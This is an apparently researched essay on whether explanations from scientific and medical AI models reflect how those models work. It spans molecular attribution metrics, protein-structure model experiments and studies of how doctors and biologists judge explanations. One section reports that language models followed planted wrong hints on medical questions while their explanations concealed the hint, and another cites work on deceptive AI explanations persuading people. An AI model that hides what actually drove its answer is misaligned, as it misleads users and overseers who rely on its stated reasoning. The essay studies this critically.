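Real toxicity data come with no list of responsible atoms. Researchers then usually fall back on fidelity scores, which measure how the prediction changes when they delete the highlighted part S of a molecule G or keep only that part:

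fidelity+ = average of f(G) − f(G without S)

fidelity− = average of f(G) − f(S alone)

A high fidelity+ means the prediction needed the highlighted part, and a fidelity− near zero means that part alone was enough to produce it. Highlighting the whole molecule would score well on both, so researchers also report sparsity, the share of the molecule left unhighlighted.

In the halogen example, suppose an explanation highlights only the bromine. If either halogen is enough for the model, fidelity+ and fidelity− are both 0, so the bromine is sufficient but unnecessary. If the model requires both halogens, both scores are 1, so the bromine is necessary but insufficient. Reporting only one score would leave out either whether the bromine is necessary or whether it is sufficient.

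Deleting atoms has the same drawback as shuffling a protein's sequence, because the result may be nonsense. The measure of "sufficiency" that Dasgupta and colleagues propose avoids this by using only real inputs:

sufficiency(x) = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for an x′ that also fits the explanation of x

Suppose the explanation for a prediction of toxicity is "contains a nitro group", and a chemist's collection has 100 nitro compounds. If the model predicts that 80 of them are toxic, the explanation's sufficiency is 0.8. This figure depends on the collection, so the same explanation can be adequate for pesticides and poor for medicines. A high value could also be misleading. If every nitro compound in the collection has a benzene ring attached, the model might be responding to the ring.

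Many papers instead support their attributions by noting their agreement with textbook chemistry. In *Context-aware Graph Causality Inference for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction*, Hoang and Lee (2026) cite the strong alignment between their highlighted groups and chemical knowledge as support for their model's interpretability. Park and colleagues report that polar groups such as esters and amides raised their networks' predicted solubility and lowered the predicted preference for fat over water, as expected from textbook chemistry. Each effect had the expected direction in 88% to 100% of the molecules that contained the group.

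This kind of agreement measures plausibility, because it compares the explanation with chemists' beliefs rather than with the model's computation. Wellawatte and colleagues mention a data set in which too many of the positive examples contained a counterion, a small ion that accompanies some drugs in salt form. A model trained on that data might learn to base its predictions on the counterion. A faithful attribution would then highlight the counterion and fail the test of agreement with textbook chemistry, while an attribution that highlighted a functional group chemists expect to matter would pass but misrepresent the model.

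Agreement with textbooks is useful once other evidence has shown that the attributions are faithful. Park and colleagues scored groups of atoms by masking them and rerunning the network, so the scores measure how its output changes. The match between these scores and known chemistry is therefore decent evidence that the network has learned something true about solubility. Using the match as evidence for the attribution method as well would be circular.

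Wang and colleagues go further and train their model so that its attributions match chemists' annotations. They openly call the result plausibility and define it as

plausibility = (mean score of annotated groups − mean score of other groups) ÷ mean score of other groups

If the annotated groups average 0.3 and the others 0.1, plausibility is 2. The training raises this number directly. Because the scores come from the model's own gradients and attention weights, the training also changes the model. The model might come to rely more on the annotated groups, or it might only learn to produce gradients that look right. Deleting the groups and checking the predictions, both before and after this training, would help distinguish the two.

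### Do predicted binding poses depend on the contacts they display?

A predicted structure can work as an explanation even without an attribution. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict a protein's shape together with the position, or pose, of a small molecule bound to it. If the predicted structure shows a negatively charged phosphate beside a positively charged residue, a chemist will naturally conclude that their attraction holds the molecule in place, but the model may have based the pose on something other than the charges.

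Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by altering the binding site. They began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and replaced all 11 residues in contact with the ATP. In one version they used glycine, which has almost no side chain, so nearly all the side-chain contacts disappeared. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. In a third, they replaced each residue with one that has very different properties.

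With glycine, all four models tested left the ATP in essentially the same place, although the positive charges that had anchored it were gone. RoseTTAFold All-Atom even came slightly closer to the original pose. With phenylalanine, some models shifted the ATP, but two kept it entirely inside the pocket, and several predicted structures had atoms overlapping in physically impossible ways. Because CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, the researchers repeated the test on a complex that was not, the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor. Three of the four models again kept nearly the same pose throughout, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom had failed to find the right pose even for the unaltered enzyme.

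They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein complexes. When it reported high confidence, it placed the small molecule correctly in 78% of complexes with the original binding site and in 42% to 52% with the altered ones. Losing the contacts therefore changed the result in many cases. But in more than half of all the complexes that AlphaFold 3 had predicted correctly, the pose stayed the same even after the site lost nearly every side chain that seemed to explain it.

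Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the true poses are unknown. The models also have to put the small molecule somewhere, and an empty glycine pocket might be the best place available, but that doesn't explain why they would put it in a pocket full of phenylalanine rings. More likely, the models identify the protein from the rest of its sequence and place the molecule where molecules usually bind. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* supports this explanation, finding that the accuracy of such models correlates strongly with how similar a complex is to their training data.

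The models did respond to chemical changes. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to a bound glucose, which removes its hydrogen bonds and makes it bulkier. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group, while AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually. Boltz-1 was the slowest to respond and left even the fully methylated sugar near the original site. So how much a pose depends on the contacts it displays varies with the model and the molecule, and readers can't tell from the picture alone.

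### Changing the charges inside ESMFold

Masters and colleagues changed the inputs and observed the outputs. Changing a model's internal values can reveal more about how it produces a structure. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold*. ESMFold predicts the structure of a single protein from its sequence. Its central part has 48 blocks of computation. Each block updates one list of numbers for every residue and another for every pair of residues, and a final module turns the result into coordinates.

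The researchers studied the beta hairpin, in which two strands run side by side in opposite directions. They took the model's internal values for a protein with a hairpin and inserted them while the model was processing a protein that would normally form two helices, then checked whether it predicted a hairpin instead. In about 2,000 cases where replacing all the relevant values had produced a hairpin, they also tried replacing only some of them. Replacing only the residue lists worked about 40% of the time in the first block and less often after that. Replacing only the pair lists began to work around block 25 and succeeded about 20% of the time by block 35. The information that determines the fold seems to pass from the residue lists to the pair lists.

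They also found where the model represents electric charge. They averaged the residue lists for positively charged amino acids, s₊, and for negatively charged ones, s₋, and took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (s₊ − s₋) ÷ ‖s₊ − s₋‖

Adding a multiple of v to a residue's list makes the rest of the model process that residue as more positively charged, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. The researchers used this method to give two facing strands opposite charges or the same charge, without changing the amino acid sequence. With opposite charges, the predicted strands moved together and formed hydrogen bonds, and with the same charge they moved apart.

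This experiment is better evidence than an attribution map with the charged residues in red. It identifies an internal quantity and shows that changing it moves the structure in the expected direction in both cases. A similar experiment showed that the pair lists act as a map of distances. Multiplying them by a larger factor before the last module made the whole protein expand, while doing the same to the residue lists had almost no effect.

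ESMFold's use of charge doesn't contradict the CDK2 results, since the two findings concern different models with different tasks. The experiment also doesn't show that ESMFold calculates electrical forces. Oppositely charged residues often face each other in natural hairpins, and a model could learn that pattern from sequences and structures alone. The experiment doesn't measure how much charge contributes to an ordinary prediction either, because the researchers pushed the values further than a real sequence might.

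The study also gives a reason to be careful with attention maps. In ESMFold's middle and later blocks, a signal from the pair lists directs attention towards residues that are close together in the folded protein, so the attention map looks like a map of the structure. But when Lu and colleagues inserted values from a hairpin and then removed that signal, the number of hairpins fell only slightly. The prediction therefore depended mostly on information that reached the output by another route.

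Sparse autoencoders offer a way to search for such internal quantities without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers h as a sum of learned patterns dₖ, only a few of which are active at a time:

h ≈ b + Σₖ aₖdₖ

Here aₖ is the strength of pattern k, and b is a constant. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) applied the method to protein language models and found patterns that biologists can interpret. Suppose one pattern is active mainly at residues that bind zinc. As with a linear probe, this match alone wouldn't show that the model's predictions depend on the pattern. Researchers can test this by setting aₖ to zero and checking whether the prediction changes, much as Lu and colleagues did with charge.

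### Turning scores into prose

Few chemists want to read a table of Shapley values, so developers increasingly give the table to a language model and ask for an explanation in words. The language model works only from the table, so it can report the scores accurately and still be wrong about the predictor if the scores are wrong or don't mean what the explanation implies.

Language models do use such scores. Park and colleagues gave one a list of a molecule's five most influential groups, each tagged "higher" or "lower" to show which way it pushed another network's prediction, and had it predict the molecule's properties. When they reversed the tags, its score on one drug-activity test fell from 83.2 to 33.4, below the 50 expected from guessing, because it followed the false tags. When they instead replaced each named group with a random one, the score fell only to 80.4. The prediction depended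 far more on the tags than on which groups were named, even though an explanation built from this list would seem to be about those particular groups.

Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested in *DISSOLVR* whether a written explanation depends on the scores behind it. Their system predicts solubility with thousands of small decision trees. A language model then writes an explanation in six stages, using Shapley values, samples of the trees' rules and the prediction itself. Because the language model might ignore these inputs and write sensible general chemistry, the researchers ran the same prompts with a predictor whose internal values were random. Another language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the explanations from the real and randomized predictors agreed.

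| What the judge compared, over 30 cases | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | 1.37 |
| Reasoning | 1.53 |
| Causes named | 1.90 |
| Points covered | 2.53 |

The low agreement is good evidence that the prose was more than generic chemistry. Ramani and colleagues conclude that it is "strictly faithful" to the evidence supplied, but the test doesn't support a claim that strong, because a language model that reversed the sign of every score would also write different explanations for the two predictors. The predictors gave different solubilities, which could account for much of the disagreement about conclusions. Comparing two explanations written from the same predictor would show how much such explanations differ by chance.

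One of DISSOLVR's worked examples, for the cholesterol drug bezafibrate dissolved in an alcohol at 323 K, shows how accurate numbers can still mislead. The largest single Shapley value, −0.18, is for the complexity of the drug's structure. Temperature appears as two features, T and 1/T, with values of +0.15 and +0.14. Ranking the features individually would make complexity look like the main influence, although temperature contributed more in total. DISSOLVR avoids this by also giving the language model totals for groups of related features.

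The same example has a second problem that is harder to avoid. Part of DISSOLVR compares the drug's properties with the solvent's, and the explanation of why the two are compatible relies on the attention weights from this part. The largest weight, 0.59, links the drug's flexibility to a measure of polar surface area. But the features from this part changed the predicted solubility by only +0.0024 in total, compared with +0.29 for the temperature group. The explanation reports the large weight correctly, but unless larger effects cancelled out, that weight had almost no influence on the prediction.

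*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) measured this kind of error directly. It used a model that predicts whether a patient with mild memory problems will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The model was designed to use six kinds of information, including brain scans, spinal fluid and genotype, but patients' records often lack some of these. Developers commonly fill the gaps, for example with the average value for other patients, and a Shapley calculation then scores the filled-in values like any other input.

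Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and measures its share of the total:

phantom share = sum of |φ| for the missing tests ÷ sum of |φ| for all the information

Kamalov took 307 patients with complete records, hid up to four kinds of test, and compared five ways of handling the gaps. The missing tests received 12% to 23% of the total score on average, and 28% to 45% when all four were missing. One combination appeared to have no phantom attribution, but only because it used the average as both the filler and the reference value. When Kamalov used a sample of real patients as the reference instead, the missing tests' share rose from zero to 18% for the same model and patients.

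When an average value stands in for a missing scan result, its score may be faithful to the computation, because the model did use that value. But the score is misleading if the table labels it "amyloid PET" and a doctor reads it as the result of a scan the patient never had.

Four language models then turned the tables into 51,200 short reports for doctors. The strongest, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reported the scores almost perfectly. In a sample of its reports, only two of 4,228 claims about whether something raised or lowered the risk contradicted the table. But doctors also need to know whether a missing test is worth ordering. Because the hidden results were real, Kamalov could put them back and see whether the predicted risk changed by at least 10 percentage points. When Sonnet wrote freely, only 17% of its statements about this were right. When the prompt also named the missing tests, 6%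 were right.

These statements required information that the table didn't contain. A Shapley value for an average scan result describes the effect of that average, but how useful a scan would be depends on how the patient's own result would change the prediction. Some reports confused the two, arguing for instance that a scan was unlikely to matter because its Shapley value was small. Giving Sonnet a template with a separate field for each missing test raised its accuracy to 82%. Accuracy reached 99.9% when a program checked each statement against the predictor's response to the real result and sent the errors back for correction. That check was possible only because the study already had the results of the missing tests, which a doctor deciding whether to order a test would not have.

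## Are scientists persuaded by explanations that do not reflect the model?

Some scientists are probably persuaded by explanations that do not reflect the model. In the experiment closest to this question, doctors judged image classifiers mainly by whether the explanation highlighted the right part of an X-ray, even when a score showed that the explanation was unfaithful. However, most of the relevant experiments tested clinicians or the public, and few varied faithfulness. The evidence on working scientists consists mainly of ratings, which measure whether an explanation seems good.

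### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could test whether unfaithful explanations persuade scientists by using a model that predicts which compounds are toxic. They would need to know which chemical group each prediction depends on. For each prediction, they would write one explanation naming the group the model relied on and another naming a group it ignored, and a panel of chemists would confirm that the two are equally convincing. Other chemists would then see one of the explanations and decide whether to drop the compound. If they accept the predictions equally often with either explanation, unfaithful explanations persuade them as well as faithful ones do. These chemists should also predict the model's output for a slightly altered compound, because a faithful explanation ought to improve their predictions and an unfaithful one ought to mislead them.

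The experiment has to measure decisions because more trust is not always better. Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A simple measure is

reliance score = share of right predictions accepted − share of wrong predictions accepted

Someone who accepts everything scores 0, and someone who makes no mistakes scores 1. Suppose 80 of 100 predictions are right. Without explanations, a chemist accepts 60 of the 80 right predictions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for a score of 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. With explanations, the chemist accepts 72 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, and the score falls to 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The chemist has become worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but makes 76 correct decisions instead of 70 because most of the predictions were right. If a study measured only trust or overall accuracy,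 these explanations would appear to help.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has an extreme version of this problem. All the advice in the study was correct, so the best strategy was to accept all of it. The improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the explanations would have helped anyone reject incorrect advice.

### Doctors and the faithfulness score

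In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) varied faithfulness and plausibility separately. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine recommending image classifiers to an organisation. For each classifier, they saw an image, a map of the regions that had supposedly mattered to the classifier, and a faithfulness score. The map highlighted either a relevant region, such as the diseased part of a lung, or an irrelevant one. The score was either very high or very low, for example 0.95 or 0.05.

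The score treats the explanation as a simple model, g, that tries to imitate the classifier, f, on slightly altered versions of the image:

F = altered images on which g and f give nearly the same output ÷ all altered images

A score of 0.05 means the two agree on only one altered image in twenty. The map then contains almost no information about the classifier, so a reader should ignore it.

Participants rated each classifier from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much the average rating rose when the map highlighted the right region instead of the wrong one, and when the faithfulness score was high instead of low.

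| Who judged what | Right region, score high | Right region, score low | High score, region right | High score, region wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, chest X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, butterflies they had learned to tell apart | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, chest X-rays | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors, butterflies they had not learned to tell apart | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

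The most important result is that a map in the right place raised doctors' ratings by 1.11 points even when the score showed that the map didn't reflect the classifier. One doctor described checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which an unfaithful map can't show.

The students did much the same after a short lesson on telling male monarch butterflies from females, so the habit doesn't depend on years of training. Once people have a rule for what the right answer looks like, they seem to check the explanation against it.

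Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weak. Among participants without the relevant knowledge, only one of the four effects of the faithfulness score (the 0.80) was statistically significant after a correction for running 36 tests. The students who looked at X-rays hardly responded to the score or the map. The doctors may also have given faithfulness some weight. A high score raised their ratings by 0.82 when the map was in the right place, though this narrowly missed the corrected threshold. The paper gives that threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 ÷ 36 is about 0.0014, which fits the results marked as significant.

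The classifiers were imaginary, and the researchers drew the maps by hand. Participants decided whether to recommend a model, without using it to diagnose a patient. They were also given a number for how faithful each explanation was, which readers of real explanations rarely have. If doctors gave that number little weight when they had it, they are unlikely to look for it when it is missing.

Experts are often right, though, to distrust explanations that clash with their knowledge, and they will catch many bad models this way. If a faithful map highlights the wrong part of the lung, the classifier is relying on something irrelevant, and a doctor should reject it. But this habit gives no protection when a bad model comes with a plausible, unfaithful explanation. It could also lead a scientist to reject a model that has found a real pattern nobody knew about, and finding such patterns is one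 of the main reasons for using these models in research.

Interviews suggest that clinicians judge explanations in a similar way in practice. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) talked to psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a screening tool. Attributions for and against each prediction supported the psychologists' trust because they resembled clinical reasoning. That trust was conditional, however. The psychologists would use the tool for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview, and wanted continuing data on its performance. Such data can justify relying on a model even if its explanations are unfaithful.

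### Medical explanations that leave out the hint

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the faithfulness of medical explanations and also asked people what they thought of medical answers, but the two parts used different texts. The study used ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

For the faithfulness tests, the models answered 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one test, the researchers added a hint stating that a wrong option was correct, and asked the models to give two to four sentences of reasoning with each answer.

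| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Someone reading an answer from ChatGPT-5 or Gemini would therefore have seen a short clinical argument for the wrong option and no sign that a hint had led to it. When the hints were correct, none of the 300 explanations mentioned them. DeepSeek-R1 similarly left out helpful hints when explaining its answers to logic puzzles. The researchers searched for mentions by phrase, so they may have missed subtle ones. Claude followed wrong hints about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned them, so its answers were no safer when it disclosed the hint.

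Another test checked whether the models would favour option B when the prompt began with three solved examples in which B was always correct. They wrongly chose B only 1–2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but there was almost no influence to report.

In the third test, the researchers checked whether the evidence the model cited affected its answer. For each step of reasoning, the model had to quote the words in the question that supported it. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only 10–12% of these deletions changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that the explanations were often unfaithful. But exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, such as a baby's repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. Deleting one clue may not change the answer even if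 the model used it, as with masking one of two halogens.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions corrected answers more often than they spoiled them, but they compared percentages of groups of very different sizes. For ChatGPT-5, deletions corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones. Because it had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, a deletion corrected about 2.5 answers and spoiled about 4.6 on average. All three models became less accurate. The hint test is much better evidence of unfaithfulness.

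In the human part of the study, five doctors and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 health questions that people had posted online. On a scale of 1 to 5, the doctors' average ratings for medical accuracy were 4.03 for ChatGPT-5, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. The laypeople's ratings for trustworthiness hardly differed, at 3.98 for ChatGPT-5, 3.91 for Claude and 3.83 for Gemini. They found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, although the doctors rated them the least accurate. Laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when they were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47, but for the other two models the correlation between trust and accuracy was close to zero.

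The study shows that these models write unfaithful explanations and that laypeople can't easily tell which answers are better. It didn't test whether unfaithful explanations persuade people, because nobody rated the explanations from the hint test.

### People expect a model to agree with them

People often have a mistaken idea of how a model works before they read any explanation. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict which of two labels an image classifier would choose. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture of a barn as a flagpole. Two thirds of the images were ones the classifier got wrong.

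Without explanations, 76 participants predicted 85% of the classifier's right answers but only 33% of its mistakes. They mostly assumed that it would label images as they did. A group of 66 people also saw highlight maps and example images, which the researchers had selected to help a simulated learner reach the classifier's answer. This group predicted more of the mistakes (44%) but fewer of the right answers (79%).

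The explanations therefore helped people notice errors, with a small drawback, but did not give them a good understanding of the classifier. Overall accuracy rose from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 55%, and people still missed more than half of the mistakes.

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked 118 people, only eight of whom had any experience in healthcare, to predict whether a classifier would diagnose pneumonia from each of 12 chest X-rays. The classifier was wrong about half of them. Some participants saw a counterfactual, an altered X-ray that should receive the opposite diagnosis. Others saw highlight maps made with LIME or LRP, two common methods. The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's decisions better by about 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect.

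This may be because the classifier relied on cloudiness in the lungs. A highlight map shows where the classifier found something important, but healthy and cloudy lungs differ in the same places. A counterfactual shows the same lung with more or less cloudiness. People who saw counterfactuals were also more confident than the others when their predictions were right, but not when they were wrong, so in this case confidence and understanding improved together. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the highlight maps helped.

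Mertes and colleagues also had most of what they needed to test the effect of faithfulness. Their image generator took the classifier's decisions into account, and 95% of its images changed the diagnosis as intended, compared with only 38% for a standard generator that did not use the classifier. Participants saw only images from the first generator. The test would require showing some people images from the standard generator and making sure that both sets looked equally realistic.

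### Good arguments for wrong answers

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), whose title states its main result, reports an experiment in which 1,192 people rated how much they believed true and false news headlines before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. Some saw only a deceptive verdict, which called a true headline false or a false one true. Others also saw an explanation, which let the experiment separate the effect of a wrong verdict from the effect of its explanation.

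The researchers generated both the honest and the deceptive explanations by having GPT-3 complete the phrase "This is true because" or "This is false because". The two kinds differed in truth but not in faithfulness, since both were post-hoc rationales for a verdict already in the prompt. The experiment shows that people believe convincing falsehoods, which is related to, but different from, being persuaded by explanations that do not reflect the model.

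In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check factual claims, some with a language model's explanation and others with search engine results. People relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the retrieved passages.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. This is a problem because, in Chen and colleagues' hint tests, the traces that left out a hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

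The same research offers some of the best evidence that more faithful wording can help. It measures two gaps between people and the model. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own confidence, which can be estimated from its internal probabilities. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model tell right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of explanations to match the model's confidence. Such wording doesn't tell a reader why the model chose an answer, but it accurately reports the model's confidence, and it helped people judge when to believe the model.

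### Mixed results with clinicians

Doctors have taken part in many more of these studies than chemists or biologists, but the results are mixed. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the kind of explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one had only two participants. Most measured trust by asking clinicians about it, so an increase could mean better judgement or more gullibility.

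One of the reviewed studies suggests that medical practitioners are too easily persuaded by explanations. Naiseh and colleagues gave 41 practitioners recommendations about chemotherapy. The practitioners were more inclined to accept a recommendation when it came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify the incorrect ones. In earlier interviews by the same team, some doctors and pharmacists skipped the explanations, while others looked to them to confirm what they already thought.

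In another study, Gaube and colleagues showed chest X-rays to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Correct advice with marks on the image improved the diagnoses of the doctors who weren't radiologists, but had no clear benefit for the radiologists. The marks did not noticeably change either group's confidence. A specialist may already know where to look, but a mark in the right place gives a non-specialist useful information about the patient, even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

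Explanations may also add little once a doctor has seen the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a highlight map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. These averages combine correct and incorrect AI predictions, so they don't show whether the map helped the surgeons reject errors or made errors more convincing.

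### What biologists preferred

Scientists might behave differently from doctors. A chemist choosing compounds usually has more time than a doctor with a patient waiting, and can check a claim with software or a laboratory test. But scientists often use these models on questions nobody has answered, and then they may have little besides a plausible explanation by which to judge the model's answer.

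In *BioReason-Pro*, Fallahpour, Seyed-Ahmadi and colleagues asked 27 working molecular biologists to judge the explanations of the protein model of that name. The biologists compared its output for 162 proteins with entries in UniProt, a curated database, and could look up other sources. They assessed two versions of the model without knowing which was which. Both had learned by imitating written examples of reasoning, and one had also gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for predicting the right functions.

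| Measure | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists: matched or beat the UniProt entry | 79% | 73% |
| Biologists: average rating out of 10 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge: reliability out of 10 | 6.92 | 7.56 |
| F score for predicted functions | 0.64 | 0.66 |

According to the paper's abstract, experts preferred the model's annotations in 79% of cases, but this figure includes ties. The difference between 79% and 73% could also be due to chance.

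The biologists gave the higher average rating to the version that was slightly less accurate on the full test set. They preferred it mainly for the depth of the mechanisms it described, and preferred the other version mainly because it invented less. Detailed mechanisms apparently impress biologists, and a model can produce them without being more accurate. But experts with time and reference works can catch many false claims. When the biologists preferred the more cautious version, they pointed out that the other had misidentified enzymes or reversed the direction of a pathway.

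In a separate test on short protein fragments, about which there is little to say, the version trained only by imitation invented database entries for some of them. For example, it assigned a myosin domain to a fragment of an unrelated protein, then built a detailed mechanism on that domain. The version with reinforcement learning reported that it had found no recognisable domain. These fragments were not part of the main evaluation, so the ratings don't show how many of the 27 biologists would have noticed the inventions.

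Much of the model's appeal comes from how it learned to write. Arc Institute, one of the organisations behind the model, describes in *BioReason-Pro* how GPT-5 wrote the training examples. GPT-5 received a protein's domains, interaction partners and known functions, but not its sequence, and had to reason "the way an expert would". BioReason-Pro therefore learned from expert-sounding arguments for answers that GPT-5 already had. We should expect biologists to find such text plausible whether or not it reflects how BioReason-Pro reaches its own answers.

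The biologists' ratings can't show whether an explanation reflects the model. One criterion was how well the reasoning attributed its evidence, but the biologists could judge this only from the text. Their scores for reasoning, depth and avoiding invention also rose and fell together. This might mean that good explanations are good in every way, or that a general impression influenced all three scores. Fang and colleagues found, by mixing inputs, that the model's answers mostly follow another program's guesses, and none of the criteria would have revealed this. The five experts who rated ether0's chemical reasoning had the same limitation. In both cases, scientists judged whether an explanation was good, but nobody measured whether it led them to accept a wrong prediction.

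Fallahpour and colleagues argue that the traces expose the logic behind each prediction, so researchers can judge whether the conclusions are sound, but one of their own examples gives reason for caution. They gave the model a protein that another AI system had designed and that resembles no known protein, and changed only the name of the organism in the prompt. For generic *E. coli*, the model described a ribosomal protein. It described the same sequence as a repressor that binds DNA for a laboratory strain, a membrane protein involved in infection for a disease-causing strain, and a factor that helps start protein synthesis for humans. The researchers acknowledge this sensitivity as a limitation, and consider several of the model's accounts of designed proteins biologically coherent. A biologist who saw only one of these accounts might well find it coherent too, and could not tell from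 the text how much of it came from the organism's name.

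## Does an unfaithful explanation matter if the result is right?

An unfaithful explanation does little harm when someone can easily check the result without it. For example, a laboratory test can show whether a protein binds its target, regardless of the model's explanation. The explanation matters much more when researchers rely on it instead of a check, for instance to decide which compounds to test, whether to believe an untested prediction, or where else a result should hold.

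### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science distinguish how someone thought of a claim from what supports it. Hans Reichenbach, and later Karl Popper, called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. A chemist might get an idea from a dream, but a successful experiment would still support it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) applies this distinction to neural networks. Scientists usually can't follow how a network reached its output. Duede argues that this doesn't matter if they use the output only to find a hypothesis and then justify it by other means.

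One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a number from a separate, algebraic description of the knot. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A gradient-based attribution picked out the three measurements that mattered most. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed a formula. They then constructed knots that violated it, and corrected it to a theorem:

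|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, vol(K) and inj(K) are two more geometric measurements, and c is the same for every knot of the kind studied. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so the theorem would still be true even if the attribution had misdescribed the network.

Duede's other example is predicting where aftershocks follow an earthquake. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85, where guessing scores 0.5. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions, although none was an input to the network. Discovery and justification are harder to separate here than in mathematics. The three quantities stood out because they matched the network's predictions, so a theory built on them needs its own test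 against real aftershocks.

A computer-checked proof is the clearest case in Duede's favour. A program confirms that every line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines, so a misleading commentary can't make the proof invalid. This also applies to very long proofs, such as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic has reported work on formalising. But the program can't confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, so someone who trusts a model's paraphrase of the statement could end up with a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

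Laboratory tests can play the same role in biology. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude used specialised software to design small proteins to bind to chosen targets. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 of the designs and found 354 that bound, covering 14 of the 15 targets. If Claude had attributed one protein's binding to an attraction between two charged residues that in fact contributed nothing, the explanation would be wrong, but the protein would still bind.

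Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, extends the defence to results that nobody has individually tested. He draws on reliabilism, the view that a true belief can count as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. Rathkopf judges the reliability of the whole workflow, not the model alone. AlphaFold 3 sometimes invents a compact structure for part of a protein that has no fixed shape. But its workflow generates many candidate structures, marks down those with overlapping atoms, and attaches a confidence score to each region of the one it selects. The developers checked those scores on proteins outside the training data. A biologist can therefore rely on a high-confidence region without an explanation of how the model produced it.

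### Choosing what to test

These arguments apply to results that someone has confirmed, or that come from a workflow whose reliability someone has measured. But researchers have to choose which ideas to pursue before they have a confirmed result, and explanations can influence that choice. Partly for this reason, Rathkopf rejects a sharp line between discovery and justification. Scientists decide what to pursue by judging whether an output is reliable enough to follow up, which is already a judgement about evidence.

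Poor choices cost money even when experiments catch every error:

cost per confirmed binder = cost of testing one design ÷ share of designs that bind

About 27% of Claude's designs bound, so it took an average of about 3.7 tests to find each binder. At 10%, the lower end of what Anthropic considers typical, it would take ten. If convincing but unfaithful explanations led a team to pick worse designs, the binders it confirmed would still be real, but the team would find fewer of them for the same money.

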